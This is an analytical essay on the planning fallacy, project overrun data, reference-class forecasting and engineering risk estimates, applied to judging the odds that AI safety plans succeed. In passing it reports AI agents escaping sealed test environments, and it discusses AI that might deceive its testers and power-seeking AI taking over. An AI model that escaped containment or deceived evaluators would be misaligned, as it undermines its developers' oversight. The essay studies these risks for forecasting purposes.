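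The last proposed mechanism is that people overlook some of the steps in a task. Kruger and Evans tested this in 2004 by asking people how many days their Christmas shopping would take. Those who first listed everyone they were buying for gave longer estimates. Moher, in *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions*, summarises their result as evidence that breaking a task into steps reduces the planning fallacy.

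Later experiments found that listing a task's steps can make people's time estimates longer or shorter. Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, in *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, asked students how long they would need to format a dictionary entry on a computer. Mentioning a quick step, adding italics and boldface, made the estimates shorter than mentioning no steps. In another experiment, students imagined getting ready for a date. They gave longer estimates after a reminder of an early step, taking off their jogging clothes, than after a reminder of a late one, putting on the clothes they had chosen. Mentioning steps that people would have thought of anyway had no effect. The students never carried out these tasks, so the experiments don't show which estimates were more accurate. Huang (2021), in *Unpacking Planning Fallacy*, found no reduction in the bias when online workers broke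 down a to-do list. A planner who breaks a project into steps should look for the slow and easily forgotten ones, because a list of quick steps could make the forecast worse.

### Outsiders, groups and experts

If the inside view causes the problem, people without a stake in the plan should be less optimistic. For their fifth study, Buehler and colleagues asked 123 new students to predict when someone else would finish the computer exercise. These observers predicted 8.5 days on average. The people doing the exercise had predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8, so the observers overestimated by about as much as the others underestimated. Even observers who saw only the person's plans, and not their past record, predicted 8.0 days. They were about four times as likely to mention things that might go wrong.

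Yudkowsky's essay *Planning Fallacy* advises planners to ask an experienced outsider how long similar projects have taken, and to accept the answer however long it sounds. The study supports asking an outsider, but not simply accepting the answer. The average of the two groups' predictions was 7.0 days, very close to the actual time, though this doesn't show that averaging would have improved each forecast. The observers were students with no special experience, so an experienced outsider might do better.

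Working in a group does not by itself stop people from underestimating how long a task will take. Buehler and colleagues cite a 1970 study by Kidd, in which professional engineers consistently underestimated how long teams would take to overhaul power-station equipment, even though the forecasts were group judgments. Discussion can make a group's judgment more extreme than its members' individual judgments. A later experiment on group decisions suggests that disagreement may be what makes groups helpful.

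Experience doesn't reliably remove overconfidence. In *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, Huffman and colleagues compared managers' predictions of their rank in a recurring workplace tournament with forecasts from a statistical model of their past results. By this measure, 48% of the managers were overconfident and 21% underconfident, and the pattern was similar among those with long experience of the tournament.

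Chess provides a harder test, because players receive a public rating based on their results. Heck, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*, surveyed 3,388 tournament players from 22 countries, who had played in tournaments for 18.8 years on average. The players put their own ability an average of 89 points above their actual rating on the Elo scale. The standard Elo formula converts a rating gap into an expected share of the points:

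1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−89/400)) = 0.63

The average player expected to score about 63% against an opponent with the same rating, although equal ratings imply 50%. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don't Dent Positive Self-Assessments* reports that about 60% of players thought their rating was too low, four times as many as thought it was too high.

Some of these players could have been right, because a rating reflects past games and is too low for someone who is improving fast or has had a run of bad luck. Heck and colleagues therefore checked again a year later, when only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they claimed to deserve. Low-rated players overestimated themselves most, while top-rated players were well calibrated.

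Feedback may fail because people interpret it too favorably when it is about themselves. In *An Unlucky Feeling*, Grossman and Owens (2010) gave people noisy but unbiased feedback on a quiz. On average, people who used the feedback to estimate someone else's score were accurate, but those who estimated their own score put it too high.

### Confidence during a decision

A planner's confidence can also grow while choosing a plan. In *When deciding creates overconfidence*, Boyle, Russo and Kim (2025) asked entrepreneurs in South Korea and the United States whether they would invest in an imaginary business, such as one selling a laundry additive. The entrepreneurs read an introduction and then four pieces of information on subjects such as market size and production. Boyle and colleagues had written and pretested each piece so that it favoured neither investing nor declining.

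The 68 entrepreneurs in the final analysis tended to read each neutral item as support for whichever choice they already preferred. On average, this distortion was 35% of the maximum possible. Their average confidence rose from 31 to 53 on a scale of 0 to 100, and it rose more in those who distorted more. The more confident people were, the more they distorted the next item, which then raised their confidence again. People who had distorted a lot rated their own bias no higher than the others rated theirs.

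The study doesn't show that committing to a choice raises confidence in it, because nearly all the measurements came before the commitment. It had no control group, so some of the rise in confidence could have come from spending longer on the decision. An item that is neutral on average may also genuinely appeal to a particular entrepreneur. Of the 68 entrepreneurs, 20 made a final decision that didn't match the preference they had just stated, which suggests that the confidence measure was noisy. The link between distortion and confidence agrees with earlier work on doctors, auditors and mock jurors, but this experiment is only moderate evidence that distortion raises confidence.

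Boyle and colleagues suggest four remedies: collecting all the information before judging any of it, deciding what each piece is worth before comparing the options, arguing against one's own preference, and working with someone who prefers a different option. In an earlier experiment with groups of four business students, distortion and confidence stayed very low while members disagreed about the choice. An AI developer could apply the second remedy by writing down what each possible test result would mean before running the test.

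### Replications and cases of pessimism

Later researchers have found the planning fallacy in many other tasks. *Knowledge of Previous Tasks*, a study of how people predict task lengths, says that research has "almost universally" found such predictions to be biased. However, the bias is not always optimistic. *Self-regulation of time*, which concerns how students manage their work, reports that researchers disagree about whether people usually overestimate or underestimate. Some researchers measure how many minutes a task takes, and others measure the date it is finished. A student may know that an essay needs eight hours of work and still be wrong about which day they will finish it, because other things fill the week.

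People can also be underconfident about their own performance. In *Overconfidence in ability to discern cancer misinformation*, 52% of respondents underestimated how many questions they had answered correctly, but 57% overestimated how they ranked against other people. The same people could look underconfident or overconfident depending on whether they were estimating their score or their rank.

### From student projects to safety plans

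These experiments are most relevant to the dates in a safety plan. A manager predicting when a security project will finish has much the same task as a student predicting when a thesis will be done, though the project is larger and involves more people. The manager should expect the first date to be too early, and can copy the method that removed the students' bias with little effort, by looking up how late the team's last few projects were, working out when this one would finish if it ran equally late, and writing down how that could happen. The manager should give the result as a range of dates, because the method removed the bias without making the individual forecasts more accurate.

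A published target differs somewhat from a private best guess, because a company can choose a date it is sure to meet and then move staff to meet it. This may be partly why Anthropic met both of the roadmap goals it was highly confident about. Asking employees privately for their own dates and probabilities would test calibration better.

In the second study by Buehler and colleagues, students with an outside deadline expected to finish seven days before it but finished about two days before it, and 81% of them still met it. They could misjudge their own schedule and still finish on time because they knew when the deadline was, which AI safety researchers may not know about theirs.

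The experiments provide much weaker evidence about whether a plan will work than about when it will be finished. The students were predicting when they would finish work they knew how to do, and a thesis finished three weeks late was still complete. Researchers who hope to align superintelligence are predicting whether an untried method will succeed, and that method could be ready on time and still fail. It would therefore be a mistake to halve every probability in a safety plan because the students had 74% confidence and a 37% success rate.

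The chess study is a little more relevant, because it concerns ability rather than lateness. Its best-calibrated players had reached the top of a game in which every result counts towards a rating, but nobody has had comparable feedback on aligning superintelligence. APS Observer's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?* describes Sanchez and Dunning's hypothesis that complete beginners are not overconfident but become so after a little learning, before their skill catches up. If that applies to AI safety, planners may be most overconfident after their first few successes.

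## Records of past projects and engineering risk estimates

Professional planners have more experience than students and more money at stake, and many keep records of how their projects turned out. Engineers have also published failure probabilities for spacecraft and nuclear reactors, and later accidents provide a rough check on those estimates.

### How often large projects deliver

Bent Flyvbjerg of the University of Oxford has compiled the best-known database of large projects. According to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, it contains more than 16,000 projects, including Olympic Games and nuclear power plants, from over 20 fields and 136 countries. The Economist's *Why do big projects go wrong* (2023) reports that 8.5% of them met their initial estimates of cost and time, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. Flyvbjerg's Oxford colleague Alexander Budzier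 gave the same 0.5% figure for more than 22,000 projects in Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026).

Taken at face value, these figures mean that only about 6% of the projects that finished on time and on budget also delivered their benefits (0.5 ÷ 8.5), so meeting a schedule would be poor evidence that a plan works. However, a near miss and a disaster both count as failures in these figures. NASA's James Webb Space Telescope, for example, went 450% over budget but has been a scientific success.

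Cost matters least for an AI safety plan, since a developer would gladly overspend on a method that worked in time. The most useful figure would be the share of projects that delivered their benefits on time, whatever they cost. That share is at least 0.5%, but neither published percentage shows how much higher.

### The long tail of IT overruns

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, studied 5,392 information technology projects that finished between 2002 and 2014. For the 4,677 projects with both estimated and actual costs, they divided the actual cost by the estimate. The median ratio was 1.0, so the typical project cost about what its planners expected, but a few projects with enormous overruns raised the mean to 1.8. In the most extreme case, a job with a budget of $1,500 cost $425,000.

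In 495 of the projects, about 11%, the cost was more than double the estimate. Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted a power law to this group, a curve on which extreme results become rarer only slowly. By their best fit, the chance that one of these projects exceeds x times its estimate is

P(ratio > x) = (x ÷ 2)^−1.3

About 41% of the projects that double their budget therefore go on to double it again. The average cost of all projects that at least double their budget would be 8.7 times the estimate. Planners in the sample typically allowed a contingency of 15% at most, which is enough for an ordinary project but almost useless for one with an extreme overrun.

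Flyvbjerg and colleagues think the tail comes from connections between the parts of an IT system, because a fault in one component can force changes in many others. They reproduced the pattern in a computer simulation, which shows that such connections could cause a tail like this one, but not that they did. If the explanation is right, forecasts should span a wider range for a safety plan whose safeguards all run on the same software than for one whose safeguards are separate.

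### Disputes over the samples and the explanations

Critics question both the samples behind overrun figures and the usual explanations for them. The researchers in the IT study asked 367 firms to share data, and 29 agreed. Firms that track their projects carefully and are willing to publish the results may manage them better than most. The sample also leaves out cancelled projects. Both problems probably make the record look too good.

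The size of an overrun also depends on which estimate it is measured from. Flyvbjerg and colleagues measured from the final business case, and measuring from an earlier, rougher estimate would often give a different figure. If the customer asks for a bigger system halfway through, the extra cost counts as an overrun even though the original forecast may have been sound.

Flyvbjerg and his co-authors attribute overruns partly to the planning fallacy and partly to strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters deliberately give low estimates to win approval. But overruns can occur without either. When a few projects run far over budget, honest forecasts of the most likely cost will still be too low on average. In the IT data, the median estimate was accurate, but the average overrun was 80%. A government that funds the cheapest-looking of five proposals will also tend to choose one whose estimate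 is too low, even if nobody is biased.

The remedy depends on the cause. Better statistics can help a planner who is honestly mistaken, but a promoter who is exaggerating has no reason to use them. Conversable Economist's *Infrastructure projects history of understated costs and overstated benefits* (2021) describes proposals to reward accurate forecasters with bonuses and penalise inaccurate ones, in extreme cases through the courts. An AI developer that wants to release a model has a motive to understate the risk, so it may need outside checks as well as better methods.

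### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting is a formal way of taking the outside view that Kahneman and Tversky recommended. A planner who uses it goes through four steps:

1. Choose a class of past projects that resemble the plan and are numerous enough to give a useful distribution.
2. Find out how far each project's result differed from its forecast, and arrange the differences from best to worst.
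3. Decide where the plan belongs in this distribution. Without strong evidence that it is better or worse than usual, it belongs in the middle.
4. Adjust the plan's own forecast by the overrun that matches the level of certainty required.

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) explains that the method moves the planner's best guess towards the average for similar past projects and widens the range around it to match the spread of their results.

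*Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) gives figures for a railway with an initial estimate of £4 billion. Investors who accept a 50% risk of overrun should add £1.6 billion, or 40%. Those who will accept only a 10% risk should add 68%, about £2.7 billion. An investor who wants an 80% chance that the budget is enough needs a figure between these two. If the distribution between the two points follows a normal curve,

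extra = 40% + (0.84 ÷ 1.28) × (68% − 40%) ≈ 58%

where 0.84 and 1.28 are the numbers of standard deviations above the middle that cover 80% and 90% of cases.

| Chance that the budget is enough | Addition to the estimate | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | £5.6 billion |
| 80% | about 58% | about £6.3 billion |
| 90% | 68% | £6.7 billion |

The normal curve is reasonable for estimating values between two known points, but it would be unreliable beyond the 90% level, where a long tail could make the required budget far larger.

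A planner can apply the same steps to delays, but needs enough past cases. Anthropic has closed only five of its original roadmap goals, so if a planner used them to set a date with an 80% chance of being met, that date would depend on the results of one or two goals.

*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes a version that also includes Kahneman and Tversky's correction of the planner's own guess. As a formula,

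corrected forecast = class average + r × (own forecast − class average)

where r is the correlation between past guesses and results. In the earlier example of a six-month guess and a twelve-month average, an r of 0.3 gives a forecast of 10.2 months.

### How the UK Treasury adjusts for optimism

The British government requires its officials to correct their project estimates for optimism. They should base the correction on their own organisation's past projects. If they have no such evidence, they can use the Treasury's generic percentages, which come from a study of past projects by the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald, according to HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance*. In an example from HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), officials estimate that an unusual civil engineering project will cost £100 million. The upper percentage for this kind of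 project is 66%, which raises the estimate to £166 million.

Officials may reduce the correction as they deal with specific risks. In the example, they find a problem that would add £30 million and spend £10 million to prevent it. The project's base cost rises to £110 million, the correction falls from £66 million to £36 million, and the total is £146 million.

This rewards officials for removing risks, but it also lets optimism affect the estimate again. The £30 million is estimated from the details of the plan, and officials who overestimate how much risk they have removed will cut the correction too far. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) recommends that planners reduce the correction only if the reduction passes "a critical test of objectivity". An AI developer is similarly tempted to return to its old estimate after an incident, once it has fixed the known fault. OpenAI repaired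 its test environments in August 2026, but another model got out in September.

### How accurate the method has been

*Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) says that reference class forecasting "has proven more accurate than conventional forecasting". The paper also recommends the method, so its assessment is weaker evidence than an independent trial would be. A fair test would compare the two kinds of forecast on many projects that had both. If the method is well calibrated, about 20% of projects should still overspend when their budgets are set to have an 80% chance of being enough.

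One expensive failure therefore neither refutes nor supports it. Flyvbjerg's team helped assess the risks of HS2, the British high-speed railway, whose costs have since doubled. That overrun would exceed even the 90% budget in the table above, but one railway in ten should exceed that budget.

### The Space Shuttle

Reference class forecasting needs data from finished projects. Engineers building something new and dangerous have few or no such projects to draw on, so they usually calculate the risk from the parts of the system. NASA's Space Shuttle is the best-known case where results later contradicted the official odds.

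When the shuttle began flying in 1981, managers put the chance of losing a vehicle and its crew at 1 in 100,000 per flight, and engineers put it closer to 1 in 100, according to a Florida Today report quoted in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011). In the Los Angeles Times article *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, a NASA director gave the official figure before the *Challenger* accident as 1 in 10,000. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, about 1 in 68. The chance of losing at least two in that many flights would have been about one in a million on the managers' estimate and 39% on the engineers'.

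Even the engineers were probably too optimistic about the early flights. NASA later applied a risk model developed over 30 years to the original designs. Pearlman quotes the resulting risks as 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 for the next 16, and 1 in 90 by the end of the programme. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives a risk of 1 in 12 for the first flight, from the same line of work.

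These later figures are also estimates, and the flights can't confirm them. At the later odds, NASA should have expected two or three losses in the first 25 flights, but it had one. The chance of one loss or none was about 25%. At the engineers' odds, the chance of at least one loss was 22%, so the early record fits both estimates about equally well.

The space shuttle flew safely many times before the *Challenger* accident, but *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights because NASA had not dealt with its main causes. The risk fell substantially only after accidents exposed those causes. The estimated risk also rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank, because more debris then struck the shuttle. An AI developer that has released ten models without a disaster may likewise have learned little about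 its most serious risks.

An official responsible for launch safety made a better estimate of the space shuttle's risk than NASA's by taking the outside view, although the shuttle's manager, John Shannon, said in 2011 that there had been no way to know the real risk at the time. Of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Allowing for early design errors might reduce this to 1 in 50 for a mature rocket. The shuttle had two solid rocket boosters, so the risk from the boosters alone would be about 1 in 25 per flight. NASA officials argued that the risk was much lower. A booster joint then failed and destroyed *Challenger*.

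Calculated odds have also been far too pessimistic. During the Apollo programme, NASA paid General Electric to estimate the chance of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely. The estimate was below 5%, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*, yet six crews landed and returned safely. NASA turned away from numerical risk analysis as a result. *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* argues that this led to an unnecessarily dangerous shuttle design. NASA had good reason to distrust the estimate, but it would have done better to find the error and keep using numerical risk analysis.

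### Allowing for unknown risks

A risk calculation covers only the dangers its analysts thought to include. In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, Cross and Vesely explain that analysts usually model a mature rocket, whose early faults engineers have already found and fixed. New rockets fail much more often. The Thor rocket failed in 5 of its 10 launches in its first year, compared with 9% of all launches worldwide between 1957 and 1999 (390 of 4,378).

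Benjamin and colleagues used such records to estimate how much risk the calculations had missed. For the shuttle's 25th flight, which ended in the loss of *Challenger*, they found that the total risk, seen in hindsight, was about five times what a detailed analysis would have found beforehand. They turned their comparisons into guidelines for new systems, some of which are below.

| Conditions | Multiply the calculated risk by | Main basis |
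|---|---|---|
| At least 125 uses of the same system, with the risk now level | 1 | Four launch systems after 125 flights |
| Little time pressure, safety first, no significantly new technology | about 2 | Early Delta flights |
| New technology, significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least as important as safety | about 5 | Early shuttle flights |
| Technology well beyond past experience, extreme time pressure, schedule far above safety | up to 10 | Early Molniya and Soyuz flights |

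Many critics would put today's AI developers in one of the last two rows. If they are right, a safety case that calculates a remaining risk of 1% would imply a real risk of 5% to 10%. These multipliers are rough, because most of the data come from space programmes and each row depends mainly on a single programme. Using them also requires a credible initial estimate, which AI developers have not published for catastrophic risk. Still, they are better than taking the calculation at face value, which amounts to using a multiplier of 1.

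Rocket engineers reduced unknown risks by letting rockets fail and correcting the causes. Benjamin and colleagues found that the chance of loss typically halved after about 40 flights. AI developers can learn from escapes from test environments in the same way, but not from a takeover.

### Nuclear reactors

Regulators in many countries require probabilistic safety assessments for nuclear power plants. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, map how each could develop depending on which safety systems work or fail, and estimate a probability for every branch. One result is the core-damage frequency, the expected number of times per year that a reactor's core suffers serious damage.

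In *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012) report calculated core damage frequencies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year) for common designs, and lower ones for some newer plants. By 2012, reactors worldwide had operated for a total of 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, and core damage had occurred at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011.

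The size of this discrepancy depends on which calculated frequency one uses and how one counts the accidents. At the higher frequency, one would expect 1.5 accidents over 15,000 reactor-years, and chance alone would produce three or more about 19% of the time. At the lower frequency, one would expect 0.15, and the probability of three or more would be 1 in 2,000. The record is therefore compatible with the most cautious calculations and is strong evidence against the most optimistic ones.

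Counting the three reactor meltdowns at Fukushima separately brings the total to five and makes the calculations look much worse. But the same tsunami struck all three reactors, so they should count as one accident in a formula that assumes accidents are independent. Defenders of the calculations can also exclude Chernobyl, because its reactor design was unlike those the quoted frequencies describe. That leaves two accidents, which would be unsurprising at the higher frequency.

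Benjamin and colleagues compare the record with the first full study of this kind, from 1975, which predicted one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. The actual rate, three in 15,000, was four times as high. But they regard only Fukushima as the kind of accident the study had modelled. Poor control-room instruments contributed to Three Mile Island, and operators' mistakes caused Chernobyl, both in ways the analysts had left out. The study's estimate was therefore about right for the accidents it covered, but too low overall because it left out other kinds.

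The gap between predicted and actual frequency is wider for large releases of radiation. Sornette and colleagues use a predicted frequency of 1 in 100,000 reactor-years, which would give 0.1 to 0.15 releases over the whole history of nuclear power. They count two to four. If the predicted frequency were correct, the chance of at least two releases would be about 1%. If Chernobyl is excluded and Fukushima counts once, only one release remains, and the chance of at least one would be 14%.

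For a larger sample, Sornette and colleagues examined 99 nuclear accidents, including smaller ones. They concluded that the calculations underestimated the frequency of losses above a billion dollars by a factor of about 100. Accidents became roughly 70% less frequent after Chernobyl, but those that did occur were no less likely to become very expensive.

*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) says that studies have "almost universally" found the calculated risks far too low. It also reports that some experts reject the comparison with history, arguing that every reactor is unique and that the industry has learned from each accident, so the past overstates the present risk. In *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?*, Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021) suggest that the estimates are too low because they can't account for cases in which the event that starts an accident also affects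 the reactor's protections, as the tsunami did at Fukushima.

Specialists use these calculations mainly to compare designs and find weak points, and don't generally treat the results as the true risk. An estimate can be useful for these purposes even if it is five times too low. An AI developer could likewise use a calculated risk to decide which safeguard to improve first, without relying on it to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

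### A funder's forecasts about its own grants

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a major funder of AI safety research and other causes. Its staff often attach predictions to a grant, such as a 70% chance that an organisation will have staff in two more countries by a certain date. In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) checked how these predictions turned out. By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions and marked 743 of them as true or false. The table groups Open Philanthropy's published counts.

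| Stated confidence | Predictions | Came true |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 86 | 17% |
| 20–40% | 133 | 33% |
| 40–60% | 251 | 53% |
| 60–80% | 224 | 67% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| Over 90% | 8 | 63% |

The staff were much better calibrated than the students in the planning experiments, and went wrong mainly when they were almost certain. Eight predictions is a tiny sample, but if each had a 95% chance of coming true, three or more would miss less than 1% of the time. This group is the worst of the ten in the original data, so some caution is needed.

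Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. Someone who gave 50% to every prediction would have been almost perfectly calibrated here, because about half came true. The Brier score also measures how well a forecaster tells likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so zero is perfect and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The staff, who spent seconds or minutes on most of their forecasts, scored 0.217, only a little better than that.

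The staff may also have done well because they were predicting other people's work, like the observers in the student experiments. The person who made a prediction usually scored it too, which could have made the results look better than they were, and another 487 predictions were overdue for scoring. Most of the predictions were about milestones, such as whether a team would hire researchers or publish a paper. They are good evidence that people close to AI safety can learn to estimate the chance of reaching such milestones, but weak evidence that they can estimate whether the research will make AI safe.

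### Which reference class fits an AI safety plan

Estimates of a plan's chance of failure vary widely with the reference class used. In drug development, where promising methods usually fail, a commonly quoted figure is that about one in ten drugs entering human trials is eventually approved. For alignment research, security against AI agents and voluntary pledges, the only past cases are the few in the history of AI safety plans.

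| Reference class | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Large projects | Cost, time and benefits as promised | 0.5% |
| Large projects | Cost and time as promised | 8.5% |
| Drug development | Approval, after entering human trials | about 10% |
| Alignment research (OpenAI's Superalignment team, MIRI, Redwood) | Reaching the original goal | 0 of 3 |
| Sealed test environments (OpenAI, Anthropic) | No agent escapes | 0 of 2 |
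| Voluntary pledges (OpenAI's computing power, Anthropic's pause) | Kept as written | 0 of 2 |
| Grant forecasts made with over 70% confidence | The predicted event happens | 73% |
| Rocket launches, 1957–1999 | No launch failure | 91% |

A planner could therefore defend almost any number by choosing the right row. The small classes are especially weak evidence. A class with no successes in two cases is compatible with a true success rate of up to 78%, at 95% confidence, and these cases became well known partly because they went wrong.

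Thor's 5 failures in 10 are a closer match for alignment than the 91%, because most rocket launches repeated a design that had flown before, while nobody has yet aligned a superintelligence. The grant forecasts are a weaker match because they concern ordinary milestones. Drug development resembles alignment research in that a method can do well in early tests and fail when it matters. But a drug company can learn from each failed trial and try another drug, and AI developers may not have time to do the same.

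Planners can reduce the problem by comparing each part of the plan with its own class of past efforts. Large projects are a reasonable guide to whether a security upgrade will finish on time, and drug trials are a reasonable guide to whether an untested training method will work. If the plan needs competitors to hold back, planners can look at how often voluntary pledges have been kept. It also helps to choose the classes before looking up their success rates.

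### The objection that AI has no reference class

Many people doubt that any of these classes applies. Sornette and colleagues write that for new technologies in general, "history is a poor guide for risk assessment", because there are too few cases and the old ones may not resemble the new. Paul Christiano also says that no reference class supports his odds of a takeover. Unlike a drug or a railway, an AI might try to deceive the people testing it, or might redesign itself. If superintelligence is unlike anything before it, averaging across these classes won't produce a reliable estimate.

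No row in the table gives the probability that a safety plan will work. But a planner who rejects every reference class is left with the inside view, which also has a bad record. NASA's officials, for example, argued that their rockets were different from earlier ones. Novelty is a reason for less confidence, since the rocket records suggest that new systems fail more often than familiar ones.

A range of imperfect reference classes can still limit how confident a planner should be. Suppose a developer claims a 90% chance that its alignment method will work, or odds of 9 to 1. Starting from the drug trials' 10%, it would need evidence 81 times as likely if the method works as if it doesn't. Starting from the grant forecasts' 73%, it would need evidence only about 3.4 times as likely. In both cases, the developer needs evidence specific to its method. *Report for the Commission of Inquiry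 Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project (2019)*, an analysis for an inquiry into a Canadian power project, sets a similar rule, that planners should depart from the reference class only on "hard evidence".

The classes limit pessimism much less. A 2% chance of success for a safety plan is within the range in the table, so critics of that estimate would have to answer the reasons for it instead of pointing to the record.

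## Calculating the chance that a plan fails

A planner can use records of similar projects to estimate roughly how likely each part of a plan is to fail, but the chance that the whole plan fails also depends on how the parts fit together. A plan that needs eight things to go right is usually less likely to succeed than any one of them. If a plan has three safeguards and needs only one to work, it can be far more likely to succeed than its best safeguard alone. In both cases, the chance of failure changes a great deal if the parts tend to fail together.

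### Steps that must all hold

Google's safety plan of April 2025 needs many things to go right. The essay *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* rates it the best plan from any leading AI company, but lists eight conditions that it depends on:

1. AI improves at a fairly predictable pace, without unexpectedly large jumps.
2. Once stronger abilities appear, there is enough time to work out safeguards.
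3. Google, or somebody else, can tell which level of capability is dangerous.
4. Tests reveal dangerous capabilities if a model has them.
5. The AI that helps with alignment research is itself aligned, or its misalignment is easy to spot, or people can use it safely anyway.
6. Google spends enough computing power on alignment research, even when other uses are more profitable.
7. An AI useful enough to solve alignment is not itself a threat to humanity.
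8. An AI that is strong, but not superintelligent, can solve alignment.

If C₁ to C₈ are these conditions, the chance that they all hold is

P(all) = P(C₁) × P(C₂ | C₁) × … × P(C₈ | C₁ to C₇)

Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier conditions have held. If the conditions are independent, meaning that knowing whether one holds doesn't change the probability of the others, the planner can multiply the eight separate probabilities. If each is 90%, the plan has a 43% chance of working (0.9⁸), so it will probably fail even though each condition is very likely to hold.

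If a plan needs eight conditions to hold, each with a 90% chance, and they may not be independent, the plan's chance of success can be anywhere from 20% to 90%. It is 90% if the conditions all fail in the same 10% of cases, and 20% if each fails in a different 10% (1 − 8 × 0.1).

The conditions for Google's plan probably tend to fail together. If alignment turns out to need an extremely capable AI, for example, conditions 7 and 8 both become doubtful. Suppose that alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that each condition holds 99% of the time if it is easy and 81% if it is hard. Each condition still has a 90% chance of holding overall. If the conditions are otherwise independent, the plan's chance of success rises from 43% to 55% (half of 0.99⁸ plus half of 0.81⁸).

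Planners can also use the calculation to find where improvement would help most. If a plan needs eight independent conditions to hold, and seven have a 95% chance while the eighth has 50%, the plan has a 35% chance of working. Raising the weak condition to 75% would increase that to 52%, but making one of the strong conditions certain would increase it only to 37%.

Condition 5 is more likely to hold than it seems because any one of three alternatives would satisfy it. If each alternative had a 50% chance and they were independent, at least one would hold 87.5% of the time. With the other seven conditions at 90%, the plan would then work 42% of the time, compared with 24% if it had only one of the three alternatives. The essay recommends more of these "breadth-first" plans, in which a second action works even if the first one's condition is false, and a third works if both earlier conditions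 are false.

A long list of conditions can be better than a short one, as the essay acknowledges in a footnote, because what matters is the probability that all the conditions hold. Ten independent conditions that are each 99% likely will all hold about 90% of the time, while two that are each 80% likely will both hold only 64% of the time.

### The multiple stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, rejects estimating an outcome's probability by listing many stages on the way to it, giving each one a moderate probability and multiplying them. He calls this the multiple stage fallacy. The method gives a tiny probability to almost any outcome, including ones that go on to happen.

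Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates this with a forecast from August 2015. The statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75%.

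According to Yudkowsky's original post, quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), the main mistake is that people rarely adjust enough for successes they have only imagined. To multiply conditional probabilities, a forecaster has to estimate each stage as if every earlier stage had already succeeded. A candidate who wins four difficult stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, and should get better odds in the fifth. People also overlook other routes to the outcome. In Trump's case, the sixth stage, a fight at the party convention, never took place because he had already won enough delegates.

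The example is only a limited criticism of Silver, because his forecast would have been low even with the markets' estimate. If he had kept 50% for each of the first four stages and used the markets' 75% for the last two together, he would have forecast 4.7%, three times his actual figure. Arbital accepts that a low forecast may have been reasonable in 2015.

The best-known estimate of this kind for AI is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022, first made public in 2021). It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, make plans, and understand how gaining power would help them. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that people would be able to build such systems by 2070 and, if so, an 80% chance that there would be strong incentives to build them. He gave a 40% chance that, if both were true, safe systems would be much harder to build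 than ones that look attractive but would seek power against human wishes.

The chance that all three of these premises are true is 21%. Adding three more premises, that such systems would do great damage, disempower humanity, and thereby cause an existential catastrophe, lowers the chance to about 5%. An existential catastrophe drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be.

Nate Soares of MIRI thinks the method helped make Carlsmith's 5% estimate too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he points out that a forecaster who tries to look reasonably uncertain about every step will get a result near 1 in 2ⁿ for n steps. That is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's estimate lies between them. Soares's own estimates were 77% with three steps and 69% with six.

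Splitting the argument therefore lowered Soares's estimate by eight percentage points, a small effect compared with the gap between 5% and 77%. Most of that gap comes from a disagreement about AI. Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that building safe systems would be difficult, while Soares gave 90%. Carlsmith also wrote a three-step version that comes to about 5%, but he deliberately kept his versions consistent, so their agreement isn't independent evidence that the number of steps made no difference.

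Carlsmith may well have set some later probabilities too low. On his original numbers, the risk would be about 10% even if the first two premises were certain (0.05 ÷ 0.52). By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, although neither premise was certain, so he must have raised the probability of at least one later premise or given more weight to routes outside the list. He may have done so because of new evidence rather than to correct for the fallacy.

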